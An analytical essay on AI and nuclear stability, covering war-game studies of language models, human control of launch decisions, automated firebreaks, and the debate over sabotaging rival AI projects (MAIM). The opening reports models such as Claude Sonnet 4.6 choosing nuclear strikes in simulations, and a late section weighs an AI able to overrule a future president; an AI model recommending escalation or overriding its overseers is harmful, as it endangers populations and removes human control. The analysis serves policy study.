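Small changes to a test can greatly change how models respond. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models to win a game in which launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent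 of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. All five answers to the same crisis question matched only 43 per cent of the time.

Earlier work had suggested that models escalate unpredictably. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran war games between invented countries and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

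These simulations can show that a model's advice is unstable or depends on details that should not matter, which is a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis. They cannot give the probability of a real nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and none of the three 2026 studies included a real leader, with advisers, doubts and a population to protect, who could stop the model from using the weapons. The results also apply only to the models tested, which companies replace every few months.

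### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers argues that such studies test a situation that will not arise, because leaders will neither give AI control of nuclear weapons nor follow its advice against their own judgement. Politicians tend to trust themselves, and autocrats are especially unwilling to share power. No data from nuclear wars exist to train a system on, and an enemy could try to manipulate its inputs. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp report that AI in nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon too.

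This is convincing about the final decision to launch, at least while leaders expect to survive long enough to make it. But RYaN had no authority to launch anything either, and it could still influence people who did, because it gave them evidence for what they already feared. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and that commanders may choose from a list of options drawn up by software. A president could reject an AI's advice to attack and still rely on its assessment that an attack was coming.

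AI Frontiers raises part of the same concern, arguing that AI makes a war started by people more likely through arms races, misjudgement and weapons that leave less time to decide. It estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten.

### Human control and automated firebreaks

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi stated that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then a White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, and that the two governments had only included the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this commitment.

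The United States had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover a warning system such as RYaN, which the joint statement with China does not clearly cover. Chris McGuire, Vaddi's fellow guest on ChinaTalk, said that AI would greatly improve early warning and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Better warning would reduce false alarms, provided officers could still question the result, as Petrov did.

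Kimball considers human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on how to define or enforce it. He proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might prevent an AI system from raising the alert level of nuclear forces or assigning them targets without approval from several officers.

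Firebreaks could create a weakness if an attacker learned to trigger them, since blocking a launch order is one of the aims of a disarming strike. Designers could reduce this risk by applying firebreaks only to actions started by an AI system and keeping the route for human orders separate. Other states would still struggle to confirm that the firebreaks existed, because no government is likely to let a rival inspect its command software.

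Some useful precautions need no new technology. Perroots suggested moving NATO's annual exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November. In 1983 the weekend and the holiday seemed to explain why Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, and American intelligence did not report the halt until about a week after it began.

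## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI before it can disarm anyone

A state that expects a rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear missiles has a reason to attack the AI project first. Launching the missiles would bring ruinous retaliation, but if the state attacked the project instead, its missiles would help to protect it, because the victim would hesitate to respond with full force. That protection disappears once the rival can neutralise the missiles, so the state would have to attack before then. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

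### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known account of this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that a state with the only superintelligence could establish a "strategic monopoly", and they expect rivals to sabotage its AI project before it succeeds. If every great power can sabotage the others' projects, and all of them know it, none has much to gain from seeking a monopoly. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

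In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a lone superintelligence might, among other things, make it possible to defeat nuclear deterrence. They worry less about any particular weapon than about a state that could invent and deploy new weapons much faster than anyone else. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

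The threats escalate in steps, giving the rival a chance to back down at each one. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project and secretly degrading its training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. If the rival carried on, the state could move to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and their power supply, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney adds the assassination of leading researchers and, as the most extreme step, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of the United States.

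To keep these threats from causing a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors say states should tell each other in advance which steps they would take, build data centres far from cities and open them to some form of inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is weak evidence of what would happen if China bombed a data centre in Texas.

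Delaney separates two claims that readers of the original paper often confused. The first is a prediction that threats and sabotage will stop any country from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation to try to bring this about, because it would let the United States and China advance slowly together. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation if they thought sabotage was likely to end in nuclear war.

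Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work might keep American AI companies below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what the companies were doing and disrupt it without missiles. This policy would conflict with efforts to prevent theft. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the companies are generally thought to be at security level two or three out of five, and only level five would stop a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority.

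### How likely the prediction is

Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as its rival, breaks the prediction into three premises, and gives a probability for each.

1. China expects to lose its government or its status as a great power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
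3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

For the first premise, he expects China to watch American AI closely and to have months or years to notice a rapid acceleration. But many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so its leaders might recognise the danger too late. For the second, he thinks China would take large risks to protect its sovereignty, but it might fear escalation or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. For the third, he thinks American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But American leaders could dismiss the threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

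On the same figures, the chance that China carries out damaging attacks is 42 per cent, not 25 per cent. There is a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. The 25 per cent estimate also leaves out threats that work before any attack takes place. Such a threat would fulfil the prediction without satisfying the second premise as Delaney words it.

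Delaney himself doubts that even an early superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon takes a similar view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers from Perry World House and RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear states have countermeasures that a superintelligence would struggle to defeat, and asks how anyone can define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine.

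Delaney's estimate depends on whether Chinese leaders believe superintelligence can defeat their arsenal. If they think it cannot, they have less to fear, though they could still worry that the United States would lose control of its AI or leave China far behind economically. Suppose the chance that they expect disempowerment is 90 per cent if they think superintelligence can defeat their arsenal and 30 per cent if they think it cannot. Delaney's 70 per cent then corresponds to a two-thirds chance that they think it can. The table varies that chance and leaves the other two premises at 60 per cent.

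| Chance that China thinks its arsenal would fail | Chance that China expects disempowerment | Chance that the prediction holds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 32% |
| 67% | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 60% | 22% |
| 25% | 45% | 16% |
| 0% | 30% | 11% |

A less frightened China would probably also take fewer risks. If the chance of damaging attacks in the last row fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the result would be about 7 per cent. A state that is confident in its submarines and mobile missiles therefore has less reason to attack anyone's data centres, and an American government that wants to protect its AI industry benefits from that confidence.

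Russia's likely response is harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia's programme is weak, but its arsenal would be the hardest to disarm, so it should be less desperate than its position in AI suggests.

### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

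A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop the next generation without human help. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that this line comes too late. Some forecasters think intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Progress towards the line is also gradual, so a government could approach it in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may have begun already, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering.

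Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. If all else fails, a state could use a small act of sabotage to warn its rival that it had gone too far.

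This is a good answer to the claim that vague threats never work. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is a distinct event that both governments would recognise, whereas they could honestly disagree about how much of a company's research its AI was doing.

States would also have trouble finding out how capable a rival's AI is, because their intelligence services would have to judge it from a distance. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, lists limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats it as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy. Abecassis adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do,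 and that a model can improve considerably after its training ends.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them under threat of sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that states could start with spying, since security at most AI companies is lax. Spying may reveal a large project, but it is less likely to show how close the project is to superintelligence.

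The risk of a mistake would add up over time. If each of two states had a 5 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed the line, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be about 64 per cent. A mistaken cyberattack might be tolerable, but a missile strike on the wrong data centre would be far more dangerous.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

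Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version of a damaged model. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI, but only slowed each other down. He argues that the threat of delay is too small a penalty to deter a state seeking lasting world dominance. States would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which is more likely to start a war.

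In a related objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. They add that everyone else would learn of its intentions when it refused to negotiate.

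A delay could matter more than Abecassis allows if the leading country is only slightly ahead. Wildeford and Delaney think American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. If the United States were six months ahead, sabotage that delayed it by six months would erase its lead, and with it any immediate prospect of disarming China. But if the United States delayed Chinese projects by the same amount, it would keep its lead.

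A leader could also make its computing harder to attack by putting it underground or spreading it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, because the largest data centres produce too much heat to be buried easily and depend on a fragile supply of chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different problem in *Against racing to AGI*. If AI helps companies fix their software and watch their buildings, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. They add that states have rarely managed to cause severe, targeted damage by cyberattack, even in wartime.

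A simple calculation shows how protection could change a rival's choice. Suppose a nuclear war costs a state 100 and the loss of its deterrent costs it 50. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will take away the deterrent, *s* the chance that an attack stops the project, and *w* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. The attack is then worth

50ps − 100w

The table applies this to three kinds of attack, with invented probabilities. In the last column, better security has made cyberattacks and covert sabotage a tenth as likely to succeed.

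| Attack | Chance it works, *s* | Chance of nuclear war, *w* | Value if *p* is 30% | Value if *p* is 60% | Value if *p* is 60%, better security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Covert sabotage | 40% | 2% | 4 | 10 | −0.8 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 20% | −8 | 4 | 4 |

Without the extra data-centre security, covert sabotage is the best choice for a state whether it sees a 60 per cent danger or a 30 per cent danger. With the security, the state does best to fire missiles at 60 per cent and to do nothing at 30 per cent. Protecting data centres can therefore deter a mildly worried rival but push a very worried one from sabotage to a missile attack.

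### Retaliation for an attack on home soil

Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts. He thinks fear of retaliation gives China a strong reason not to launch missiles at American soil, especially if the United States had publicly promised to respond. AI data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on them might look like the start of a general war. If a data centre also processed early-warning data, its loss could resemble the attacks on dual-use satellites that worry James Acton. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from an attack but would not remove this danger.

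Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, so a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also warn that competition over AI could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney agrees that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

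The RAND paper calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the attempt to build superintelligence first, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This argument is persuasive about the fear and the spying, which would exist without the proposal, but less so about the strikes, because a government that has announced a series of escalating attacks may feel obliged to carry them out.

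### Racing and shifts in power

Some writers conclude that a leader should go faster, so that rivals have no time to interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this idea as a game between two states. The table shows one state's payoff in each case, first as supporters of racing see it and then after the changes that *Against racing to AGI* proposes. The numbers show only that state's order of preference.

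| Outcome | Supporters' view | Revised view |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Supporters think racing is better whatever the rival does. On the revised view, racing when the rival does not is worth less, because a lead may not bring dominance if rivals can steal models or sabotage projects. A mutual race is also worth less, because haste increases the risk of nuclear war and of losing control of the AI.

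These changes weaken the case for racing but do not entirely remove it. In the right-hand column, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race if the rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raised the value of the first row to 4, holding back would be the better choice for any state that thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. They also warn that racing can convince a rival that it has to race too.

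Rendall and colleagues describe how competition could also lead to war by obscuring who is stronger. If each side had secretly penetrated the other's networks, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that saw its position declining would have a further reason to fight soon. Rendall and colleagues do not think a full race had begun by October 2026. China did not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips into China under certain conditions.

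Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help if a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage, although a denial would do little to remove the suspicion. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control covers decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict the use of AI to find the other side's submarines or missile launchers.

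### Limits on the tools of a disarming strike

States could also try to limit the equipment that a disarming strike would need. Interceptors are the most promising candidate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a precedent by restricting American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. Other countries can track objects in orbit, so they would notice a constellation of thousands, though they might need inspections before launch to tell interceptors from other satellites. The CBO estimates that 390 interceptors must be in orbit for each one in reach of a launch site, so a limit of 1,000 would leave two or three in reach of any site. These might stop a single missile, but they would do little against a submarine carrying 16.

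A limit on satellites that observe the ground would be harder to design, because the images that help an attacker find mobile launchers also help governments check compliance with treaties and notice preparations for war. Counting satellites would also miss improvements in the software that analyses their images.

Computing power is easier to count than software. Abecassis suggests moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other states could monitor. This would also delay the civilian benefits of AI. Limiting only military computing would avoid that delay, but the same chips can be used to design medicines or analyse radar images, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were being used for.

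Such limits would also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better methods and hardware to keep reducing the need for large data centres, and Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, the same data centre could do 32 times as much after five years. A limit could still give states time to protect their submarines and launchers.

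A verified slowdown would go further, because it would restrain the AI that designs and coordinates these tools. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would accept a slowdown only if they could detect and stop violations, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want enforcement but find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM, because it would be useful in any agreement.

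Two proposals from RAND rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win a race or slow progress. As with a second-strike capability, a country that can withstand an attack has less reason to panic. This strategy conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

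### Promises not to use a lead

The leader could instead promise not to use its AI to disarm or overthrow anyone. Like the promise of non-interference that Aschenbrenner proposes, this would be hard to enforce afterwards. As a partial solution, Delaney considers training the AI both to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without this restriction. China would need to verify that the AI had this training, and the United States would have to accept an AI that could overrule a future president.

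A narrower promise about nuclear forces would be easier to support with actions. The leader could cap its interceptors, stop following its rival's missile submarines and accept inspections of the kind proposed in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Rendall and colleagues also suggest sharing solutions to the alignment problem, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these solutions would make a rival's AI safer without exposing either side's arsenal.

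The country in the lead may refuse these limits if it expects a large and permanent advantage, because each limit would take away some of what it expects to win. It may also suspect that its rival will cheat, or worry that voters will see restraint as weakness. In the United States, private companies make many of the decisions, and the government may hesitate to slow them because it fears losing its lead.

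A government with only a narrow lead in AI has more reason to accept rules, because they would also bind a rival that overtook it. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China did the same, and that China probably would if it were worried enough to consider sabotage. If the leading government doubted that it could control its own AI, it would have another reason to agree, and it could present the slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender to threats.
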